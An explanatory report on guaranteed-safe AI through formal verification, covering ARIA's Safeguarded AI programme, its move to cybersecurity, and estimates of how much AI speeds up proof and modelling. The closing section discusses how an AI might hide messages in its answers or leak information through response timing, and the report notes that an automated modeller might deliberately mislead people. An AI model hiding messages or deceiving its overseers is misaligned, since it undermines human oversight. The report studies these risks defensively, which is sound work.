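For the claim about the list, the world model consists of an order, a list and a rule for comparing them. An order of 1,000 letters contains 951 stretches of 50, and a program looks up each one. The specification is that the machine accepts an order if and only if none of its stretches is on the list, so a machine that refuses every order would not meet it. None of this involves biology, so AI's progress in proving programs correct applies directly.

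Trying to prove the program correct would also reveal coding mistakes. If the program cut long orders into blocks of 1,000 letters and checked each block separately, it would miss a listed stretch that began in one block and ended in the next. As with the pumping total, the prover couldn't finish the proof until somebody fixed the program.

A guarantee about the machine, and not just its software, also depends on a few physical conditions. The machine must build the same sequence that the program checked, and nobody may replace the list or open the case and operate the valves by hand. Engineers can test these conditions, or design the machine so that tampering stops it from working.

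To prove that the machine never makes anything harmful, they would need to model what each molecule does in a human body, and the critics' argument about trillions of cells applies to that model. They would also need to model customers' intentions, because a vaccine developer and an attacker might order the same sequence.

The narrow claim removes nearly all of that work, but the list contains only pathogens that biologists know about and have chosen to include. An altered or newly designed sequence may do the same damage without matching anything on the list, and the machine has no information about what a customer has bought elsewhere. The machine will also refuse some legitimate orders, because harmless relatives of a listed pathogen can share long stretches of sequence with it.

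Compiling the list therefore still requires biology, but the theorem holds for any list, so biologists can add a new pathogen without anyone changing the proof. The theorem doesn't establish how much the machine reduces the chance of an attack, because that depends on how many attackers would have ordered something on the list.

### ARIA's plan in 2024

The main practical test of these choices is Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59m programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. According to Ammann's summary, ARIA originally wanted to demonstrate that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers.

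The programme had three strands.

- The tooling strand would develop languages for world models and specifications, and software for writing them and checking proofs.
- The machine-learning strand would develop the AI that uses these tools. ARIA set aside £18m for a single non-profit organisation. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals, and ARIA planned for the winner to work from the start of 2026 until the end of the programme.
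- The applications strand would put gatekeepers to work in particular industries. The call for proposals gave energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples.

According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams across the UK took part in the applications strand, two of them led by Oxford.

ARIA therefore planned to start with systems from the lower half of the table, which need a lot of modelling. This suited its aims, because verifying a cryptographic library would not have shown that a gatekeeper can control a powerful AI system.

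### What ARIA dropped, and its reasons

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, close to the deadline for final applications. Dalrymple told ARIA he had mentioned to colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed during a call.

Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. Over the previous twelve months, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. A team specialising in machine learning now seemed much less valuable, because he expected many of the capabilities the programme needed "to come online soon by default". ARIA moved the £18m to the tooling strand.

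Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications. The nine first-phase projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

According to Ammann's programme page, ARIA had wanted the demonstrations to show a way of offering AI to customers that was much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot service. That might have persuaded people to keep the most dangerous AI systems behind gatekeepers, as long as developers had not already made them openly available. ARIA concluded that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might hold back, so it decided to concentrate on cybersecurity, where it considered the need for guaranteed tools the most acute and time-sensitive.

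Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as technical adviser. Her May 2026 thesis adds a political reason to the one about AI progress. Timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient, with software and infrastructure that can withstand attacks by people with powerful AI.

Dalrymple had already given two reasons for turning to software when he proposed the firewall. First, if AI was going to change society sooner, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and feedback is much faster in information technology. Second, he wanted a toolkit that would let people oversee the long research and development tasks that AI systems were starting to carry out alone.

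### The move to cybersecurity

ARIA opened a £20m call for cybersecurity projects on 20 May 2026. Ammann's argument for it is about "pure cyber", the call's term for attacks that work only by sending data to a computer. Such an attack succeeds by finding an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers can specify what the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists.

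By the ranking above, this is the best place to start, since the program's code is most of its own world model. Defenders have also done it before. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software held up against expert attackers in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. One of its components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, or roughly one and a half lines per person per working day. Finding proofs took much of that time, and AI can now do a large part of such work. (Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.)

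Ammann's definition of pure cyber excludes attackers who trick employees, misconfigured systems, malicious code planted by a supplier, and leaks through physical effects such as power consumption. According to the call, pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs for every program would leave most of the cost. As with the DNA synthesiser, the narrower claim is easier to prove because it leaves out the people.

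Ranking systems only by ease would favour trivial programs, so the call's criteria also include how much a guarantee would achieve. A good target protects either many other systems or a boundary that attackers have to cross, and it has a realistic route into everyday use. The team must be able to state a meaningful specification and list the assumptions that remain.

The call gives preference to targets that a team can expand in stages. For SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers, a team could start with the part of the program that handles data from users who have not logged in. Guaranteeing that part is useful on its own, and the team could then work up to a complete replacement.

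Each team works in eight-week cycles. It builds and verifies a component in the first six weeks, a separate team of attackers spends the seventh trying to break it, and everyone spends the last reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attackers may look for anything the proof doesn't cover, such as a gap in the specification or a false assumption about the hardware.

These cycles show what Dalrymple meant by faster feedback. The town's engineers learned that their model lacked fires when a warehouse burned down, and such accidents can't be scheduled. In the seventh week of every cycle, a cybersecurity team can find out whether it has forgotten something, which gives it about seven chances between September 2026 and November 2027.

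A year of clean readings gives the kind of failure rate that a quantitative guarantee would need, but a week without a successful attack doesn't, because attackers choose their inputs rather than drawing them at random. It shows only that one capable group found nothing in that time. That is still better evidence about the assumptions than we would have for a system nobody had attacked.

ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams, at about £2.5–3.5m each, and one team of attackers. By October 2026, Ammann's programme page listed eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call is still open, and decisions on the next batch of proposals are due on 30 November 2026, according to Ammann's funding page. If the projects started on schedule in September, their first cycle ended only in late October, so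 there is little evidence yet of whether the change of direction has worked.

### How far the change supports the uneven-gains view

If AI speeds up proof much more than modelling, it makes sense to move funding towards systems that come with their models, as ARIA did. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann also expects the remaining risk to shift as this view predicts. As AI takes over more of the proofs, she writes, trust comes to rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to audit carefully. She plans to move from today's software to concurrent programs, then to hardware and embedded devices, and eventually to fields such as energy and supply chains, which is close to the order of the table.

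ARIA ended the second phase because the demonstrations no longer served their purpose, which would have been a reason to end it even if modelling a power grid had become easy. None of its stated reasons was that modelling physical systems had turned out to be too slow.

The cancelled strand also counts against a simple version of the uneven-gains view. It was meant to develop AI that helps with modelling as well as proof, and Dalrymple expected many of the strand's capabilities to arrive by default. If he had expected commercial models to become good at proof but not at modelling, he would have had a good reason to keep funding the modelling half. This was a forecast, and "many" allows for exceptions, but he had spent years on the problem and had £18m to allocate.

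ARIA also funds research on how to write world models. Its theory projects include *Event Structures as World Models*, by Alex Kavvos at Bristol, and work by Capucci and Myers, whose rules for combining Lyapunov functions came up earlier. ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed all three as active in September 2026, although several others had closed. These projects develop languages in which people and AI systems can write models, but they don't collect facts about any particular grid or hospital.

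The remark about faster feedback best fits the view that AI's gains are uneven, because AI may draft a model of a grid quickly but can't shorten the time it takes to test the model against the grid.

### What the supply-chain team had to do

The first-phase projects provide a little direct evidence about how much work modelling takes. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, lead a team called SAILS that set out to apply the programme's ideas to pharmaceutical supply chains. According to Ammann's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising applications. The team is now working with companies to build and test products.

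Much of the information was in people's heads, so the team had to interview them, and they had to find the time to answer. A language model can read every textbook on logistics without learning that a particular warehouse always runs late in August.

Suppose a team held 80 one-hour interviews and spent another three hours on each to transcribe it, compare it with the others and turn it into equations. That makes 320 hours. AI could do most of the 240 hours of desk work, and an AI interviewer could ask the questions, but 80 busy professionals would still spend an hour each. The team would also have to find them and persuade them to talk about their employers' weak points.

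SAILS is only one team, and it also used the interviews to look for applications that companies would value, as any start-up has to. So the number of interviews probably overstates the work that went into the models. But it may understate the work a guarantee would take, because the team has not yet shown that its models hold for a real supply chain over years of strikes, recalls and epidemics.

ARIA may return to such systems before the programme ends. Ammann leaves open how quickly verification can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, and whether that will justify another call for applications in 2027.

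## Estimating how much sooner the guarantees arrive

How quickly verification can spread from software to grids and supply chains depends on how much of the work AI speeds up. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much faster a program runs on more processors, gives a rough answer. Suppose a job has three parts. Each takes a share *s* of the work, and AI makes it *g* times faster. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

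1 ÷ (*s*₁/*g*₁ + *s*₂/*g*₂ + *s*₃/*g*₃).

The table applies this to two projects that each take 100 days without AI. The gains and shares are illustrative, because nobody has measured all of them on a single project.

| Part of the work | Gain from AI | Days in a project with a lot of modelling | Days in a project that is mostly software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 100 times | 40 → 0.4 | 70 → 0.7 |
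| Specification | 2 times | 20 → 10 | 25 → 12.5 |
| World model | 1.2 times | 40 → 33.3 | 5 → 4.2 |
| Total | | 100 → 43.7 | 100 → 17.4 |
| Overall speed-up | | 2.3 times | 5.8 times |

If proofs took no time, the project with a lot of modelling would still take 43.3 days, and the overall speed-up would still be 2.3. Making proof a million times faster instead of 25 times faster would therefore barely shorten that project. Doubling the speed-up in modelling, from 1.2 to 2.4, would cut the project to 27 days. In the software project, most of the remaining time goes on the specification.

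### Where the work went in seL4 and CompCert

The best real figures for how the work divides come from seL4, the verified microkernel that DARPA's programme used. Published totals vary a little, but Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, puts design, documentation, coding and proof at about 25 person-years in total, much of it spent on new research and tools. The project produced 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code.

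A summary by Justin Lin breaks down the kernel-specific work. It is second-hand, but it is the only breakdown by part available here for a finished system of this size. The abstract specification took 4 person-months and the proof took about 11 person-years. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, which seems to include two years on a prototype in the programming language Haskell. Of the total of about 13.5 person-years, 81% was proof, 16% was coding and 2.5% was specification. Most of the proof work was showing that invariants still held after each operation, a task AI systems now do well.

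If AI made proof 100 times faster, coding 10 times faster and specification twice as fast, the 13.5 person-years would shrink to half a person-year, a speed-up of 27. But the Haskell prototype was partly a way of working out what the kernel should do. If its two years count as specification, the project would take 1.3 person-years, a speed-up of about 10.

Lin's breakdown has no entry for a world model. The original proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2009). The modelling share was close to zero because the team assumed these things instead of checking them, which was reasonable for a kernel. Extending the guarantee to the processor would require additional modelling work.

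Moving CompCert to Lean took six weeks, about a 26th of the three person-years that the first version had taken, although the agents were translating an existing proof. The agents used most of their tokens on the definitions and theorem statements. Tokens aren't hours of human work, but this is roughly what we would expect from Amdahl's law, since most of the effort goes into deciding what to prove once proving it takes little effort.

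A guarantee also has to be kept up to date. In *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) described seL4's proof as the only one of its size that people had kept current while the system changed, over almost a decade. AI should help a great deal with repairing proofs, since most changes to a program break the proof without changing the program's purpose. But if the surroundings change, for example because the town builds 100 new houses, somebody has to revise the range of demand before an AI system can redo the proof.

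Comparable records for physical systems are hard to find, so the 40% share for modelling in the first table is a guess. It could easily be 20% for a battery or 80% for a national grid.

### How much stronger the guarantee gets

AI could also make guarantees stronger. A guarantee can mislead people in three ways.

- The verifier accepts a system that doesn't meet the specification in the model.
- The specification allows something that people find unacceptable.
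- The world does something that the model excludes.

If the proof, the safety specification and the world model are all correct, nothing unacceptable happens. The chance of an unacceptable outcome is therefore at most the sum of the three chances of error, whether or not the errors are independent. If each is at most 1%, the limit is 3%. A perfect proof lowers that limit only to 2%. If the world model instead has a 10% chance of being wrong, a perfect proof lowers the limit only from 12% to 11%.

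Engineers can sometimes multiply failure rates instead of adding them, which gives a much lower total. This works for the town's two independent pumps because either pump can make up for the other. But a correct proof can't make up for a world model that leaves out fires, so the town would need a backup for the whole guarantee, such as the monitor that turns the pump on when the flow meter shows too much demand.

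### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

There is some evidence about which of the three, the verifier, the specification or the world model, goes wrong in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several computers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one fails. All three came with machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs.

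| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven code linking the proven part to the network and the operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could pass incorrect programs if the operating system sent it a signal |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required a server to carry out each request only once |
| The proven protocols | 0 | |

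All 11 bugs in the linking code arose because something didn't behave as the proof assumed, so they are closest to errors in a world model. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a kind of connection that can lose or repeat messages. Verdi's proof didn't account for memory running out, and its server crashed if one of the copies fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function in the proven code used up the memory set aside for it.

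With perfect verification tools, 13 of the 16 bugs would have remained.

One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose servers recognised repeated requests and ignored the copies. Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. If the town sent its pump commands through the altered system, a command to add 10 m³ that the network delivered twice could add 20 m³. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that they didn't take the property they had proved to include this feature. They added a comment to the code saying so. A better prover wouldn't have settled this disagreement about what the specification should say.

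The sample is small, at sixteen bugs in three prototypes, and the researchers may have missed some kinds of failure because they left out bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware. But they found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of searching, while mature systems without proofs have many, so proof seems to work very well on what it covers. The seL4 website cites a study of compilers as similar evidence. Researchers in that study spent about six years of processor time generating test programs and could not make CompCert's 2011 development version produce wrong code.

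The result for IronFleet complicates the sum of errors. IronFleet had the fewest unproven components of the three systems, and the researchers found no bugs in its linking code. Its developers had proved, for example, that every message fits into a network packet, while Verdi crashed on messages that were too large. Fonseca and colleagues concluded that proving the communication code correct would have prevented about half of the 11 bugs. Easier proofs can therefore also reduce errors in the model when the surroundings are software, because engineers can prove what they previously assumed, which they can't do for fires.

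### What the arithmetic leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that people finish one part before they start the next and that AI doesn't change how much work there is. Both assumptions are partly wrong.

If three teams worked in parallel on the 100-day modelling project, it would take 40 days without AI, the length of its longest parts, and 33 days with AI, the time for the world model. That is sooner than the 43.7 days it takes with AI in sequence, but AI makes the parallel project only 1.2 times faster, because the other teams finish before the world model is done. In practice the teams can overlap only partly. The specification uses the model's terms, and the proof needs both, so people would have to work from drafts and redo some of the work.

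Faster proofs also let engineers try more models and specifications. If a proof takes an hour instead of a year, they can find out the same day that a draft is missing a condition. Suppose half of the 40 days of modelling went on mistakes that engineers discovered at the site, and failed proofs now reveal half of those mistakes at the desk. The modelling then takes 30 days, or 25 after AI speeds it up by a factor of 1.2, and the overall speed-up rises from 2.3 to 2.8. This improvement is limited to mistakes that show up in a proof, which the missing fires did not.

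The largest effect may come from replacing modelling with proof. A precise model needs a lot of data, but a cautious one can get by with less if somebody can prove safety in all the extra cases it allows. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, early 2025) makes this argument. Like the tank's range for demand, a cautious model has to be right but not exact.

Ammann argues that it's possible to guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body. It would be enough to check whether any protein the virus makes could pair with any protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus in. Each check involves a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. A rule based on these checks would block some useful gene therapies, and she says that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities. The scheme also covers only infection, so a sequence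 that codes for a toxin would need another model.

Cautious assumptions can make physical systems more expensive, however. The town can avoid studying how often fires last two hours by assuming that any fire might, but then it has to buy a 95 m³ tank instead of a 70 m³ one. AI's progress in proof lets the town spend money on steel instead of time on research, which is often worthwhile.

AI may also begin to run experiments. If the gain in modelling rose from 1.2 to 5, the modelling project would take 18.4 days and the speed-up would be 5.4, about the same as for software. Laboratory work on a pump might well speed up that much, since robots can work through the night and several pumps can run side by side. But establishing some failure rates will still require thousands of hours of operation without a breakdown. And since powerful AI changes the world it acts in, people will have to redo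 some models more often.

### Whether the help comes too late

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that AI will not help with modelling until it is too late. His critique is one of the most substantial that Ammann answers. Dickson accepts that AI helps with proof, but he thinks the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification, where he sees much less evidence that it helps.

He argues, roughly, that human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, on simulating cells and on mapping brains, and are still far from the models that a strong guarantee would need. Artificial general intelligence usually means an AI system about as good as a human expert, so it would add many more experts of the same quality, which might not change this. He thinks only a superintelligence could, and by the time one exists, the AI systems that people wanted to guard against will already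 be here.

Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, expect AI itself to overcome these difficulties. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro wrote that AI was quickly approaching the point where powerful tools for proving theorems, translating requirements into formal language and building verified software and hardware would be widely available. Like the defenders who cite bridges, he pointed out that engineers already handle a complicated world by simplifying it. He added that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will probably find its weaknesses.

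This last argument may explain why people want guarantees, but it doesn't make them arrive any sooner. Omohundro's point about simplification bears more directly on the timing. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), he wrote that he had often seen people misunderstand how physics and experimental data combine into engineering models. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig replied that he doubted whether probabilities suit human behaviour or unique large-scale events at all, and preferred to assume the worst case.

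Ammann agrees with Dickson that people will have to produce models and specifications much faster than they have in the past. But she expects ordinary AI progress to provide most of the speedup, well before superintelligence. She has in mind an assistant that suggests parts of a model, proposes edits and looks for surprising consequences, much as coding assistants already did for programmers. She also wants AI to search the scientific literature for hypotheses. People would still audit the finished models, because a fully automated modeller could make mistakes or deliberately mislead them.

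When she wrote this, her evidence was mostly about proof and code. The success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. For modelling, she cited WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a program that describes its surroundings. Since then, AI systems have learned to write and fit models of small simulated systems, which supports her argument. But no one has yet demonstrated that they can do this for something as complicated as a grid.

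Dickson seems to be wrong about intellectual work. A million hours is about 500 person-years. If AI multiplied that by a thousand, the result would be half a million person-years of expert effort, and it is hard to believe that this would achieve nothing in a field where the bottleneck is ideas, programming or reading. He is much more persuasive about measurement, because a thousand times as many experts can't make a drought happen sooner or read the state of a brain that nobody has scanned.

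The two sides also have different applications in mind. Dickson considers guarantees against engineered viruses, misinformation and loss of control. Ammann replies that guaranteed-safe AI suits well-understood fields and isn't promising for chatbots. One commenter, who said he had been offered co-authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, objected that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful AI in general to argue that they are needed. He called the proposal "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that nobody had promised big projects so soon.

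The objection about changing domains is fair. It also means a single date for "guaranteed-safe AI" isn't much use, because the easy cases will arrive long before the ones people worry about most.

### Plans and what happened to them

In his early 2024 plan for ARIA, Dalrymple expected AI to help a lot with modelling. ARIA's original programme page proposed using frontier AI to help experts build "best-in-class mathematical models of real-world complex dynamics" and to train systems that people could verify. ARIA hoped to have shown such systems working in critical industries by the end of 2027.

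AI then progressed faster than ARIA had planned for, so ARIA changed its plan but kept and expanded the tooling. ARIA first aimed the toolkit narrowly at controlling physical systems, and it now also covers software, hardware and groups of AI agents. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that if the programme succeeds, other people will build the most important applications after it ends.

Dalrymple knew the field as well as anyone, yet AI surprised him within two years, which is a good reason to distrust precise dates, including the ones below.

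Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily leave more time to spare either. Suppose a guarantee for some system would take ten years without AI, and people expect to need it in ten years. If AI speeds up the work by a factor of 2.3, the guarantee takes about 4.3 years. But if the same progress means that people need it in three years, it arrives more than a year late instead of on time.

Ammann's thesis gives some idea of the time available. It leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A 4.4-year project started in late 2026 would finish in spring 2031.

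The thesis also cites recent evidence that AI's ability to work alone is growing fast. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of programs for biologists, a job that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. The thesis also cites METR's measurements of the length of the software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2027, the tasks will be 4 times as long if the seven-month rate continues, or 28 times as long if the 89-day rate does.

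This extrapolates a trend that may not continue. But if it is even half right, AI will soon be able to do most of the proof and coding for a large verified system by itself. The waterworks will have collected only about 14 more months of meter readings by then.

### Separate estimates

**Software.** A small expert team can probably guarantee a program of about 10,000 lines in months instead of years, if the program does one thing at a time and people already agree on its specification. This estimate rests mainly on the CompCert port and on seL4's effort records, which give 0.5 to 1.3 person-years after applying assumed gains. Such projects could become routine by about 2028. Software in which many programs run at once will probably take a few years longer, but this is little more than a guess because AI has had so little practice with it. ARIA's cybersecurity teams, whose cycles run until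 November 2027, should provide better evidence.

Judging by Fonseca and colleagues' count, the proven code in these systems will probably be very reliable, but most of the remaining failures will come from where it meets the hardware, the network and its users. AI can help there too, because the researchers' testing toolkit for these places found 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

**Engineered machines.** Guarantees of narrow claims about a single machine, such as that a battery's charge always stays between two limits, should arrive soon after those for software, because the manufacturer supplies most of the model. Claims that depend on rare events or on many connected machines will take longer. If such a guarantee would have taken ten years without AI, a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.8 times would cut that to about four years, so the first ones might arrive in the early 2030s.

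This estimate is much weaker than the one for software. The ten years and the shares are assumptions, the gain of 1.2 in modelling was not measured, and the direct evidence about the work comes mostly from simulators and one team's interviews about drug supply chains. A gain of 5 in modelling would halve the time again. But if the work required decades of clean data, no such speed-up would matter unless engineers found a physical limit that made the data unnecessary.

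Engineers can offer a weaker guarantee sooner by limiting how long it lasts. Ammann suggests running a system for a short period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. If the model is wrong in one hour out of 10,000, a guarantee for a day holds with probability 99.8%, compared with 42% for a year. Renewing the daily guarantee for a year still gives 42% overall, unless the daily check reveals something new. Short guarantees therefore help with problems that build up slowly, such as a drought, but not with sudden ones, such as a fire.

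**Open-ended agents.** There is no sensible date for a guarantee that an AI system will have acceptable effects when it advises, persuades or negotiates with people in unfamiliar situations. If 80% of the work is modelling, 15% is specification and 5% is proof, the gains in the first table make the whole only about 1.35 times faster. This assumes that the work can be finished, which Ammann's reply gives some reason to doubt. She thinks the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, except where those actions average out.

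Guarantees about what an agent can do itself, like the negotiator's price limit, may come much sooner, because they are guarantees about software. Engineers could also prove that an agent can't open certain files or send messages outside a network. How much these guarantees protect people depends on what the agent is still allowed to do.

Ammann describes a stricter version for an AI system that might hide messages in its answers. The system has to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. For example, the town could ask for the pumping schedule that uses the least electricity, with a rule for breaking ties, and the AI could not hide a message in the schedule.

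Commenters on her reply pointed out that someone might learn more from how long the AI takes to answer, and that the bits add up over many questions. The answers to a thousand questions could carry 1,000 bits, enough for a message of 125 characters. Another commenter asked what fraction of valuable work has a single answer that a machine can check. A pumping schedule has one, but most advice to a worried resident doesn't.
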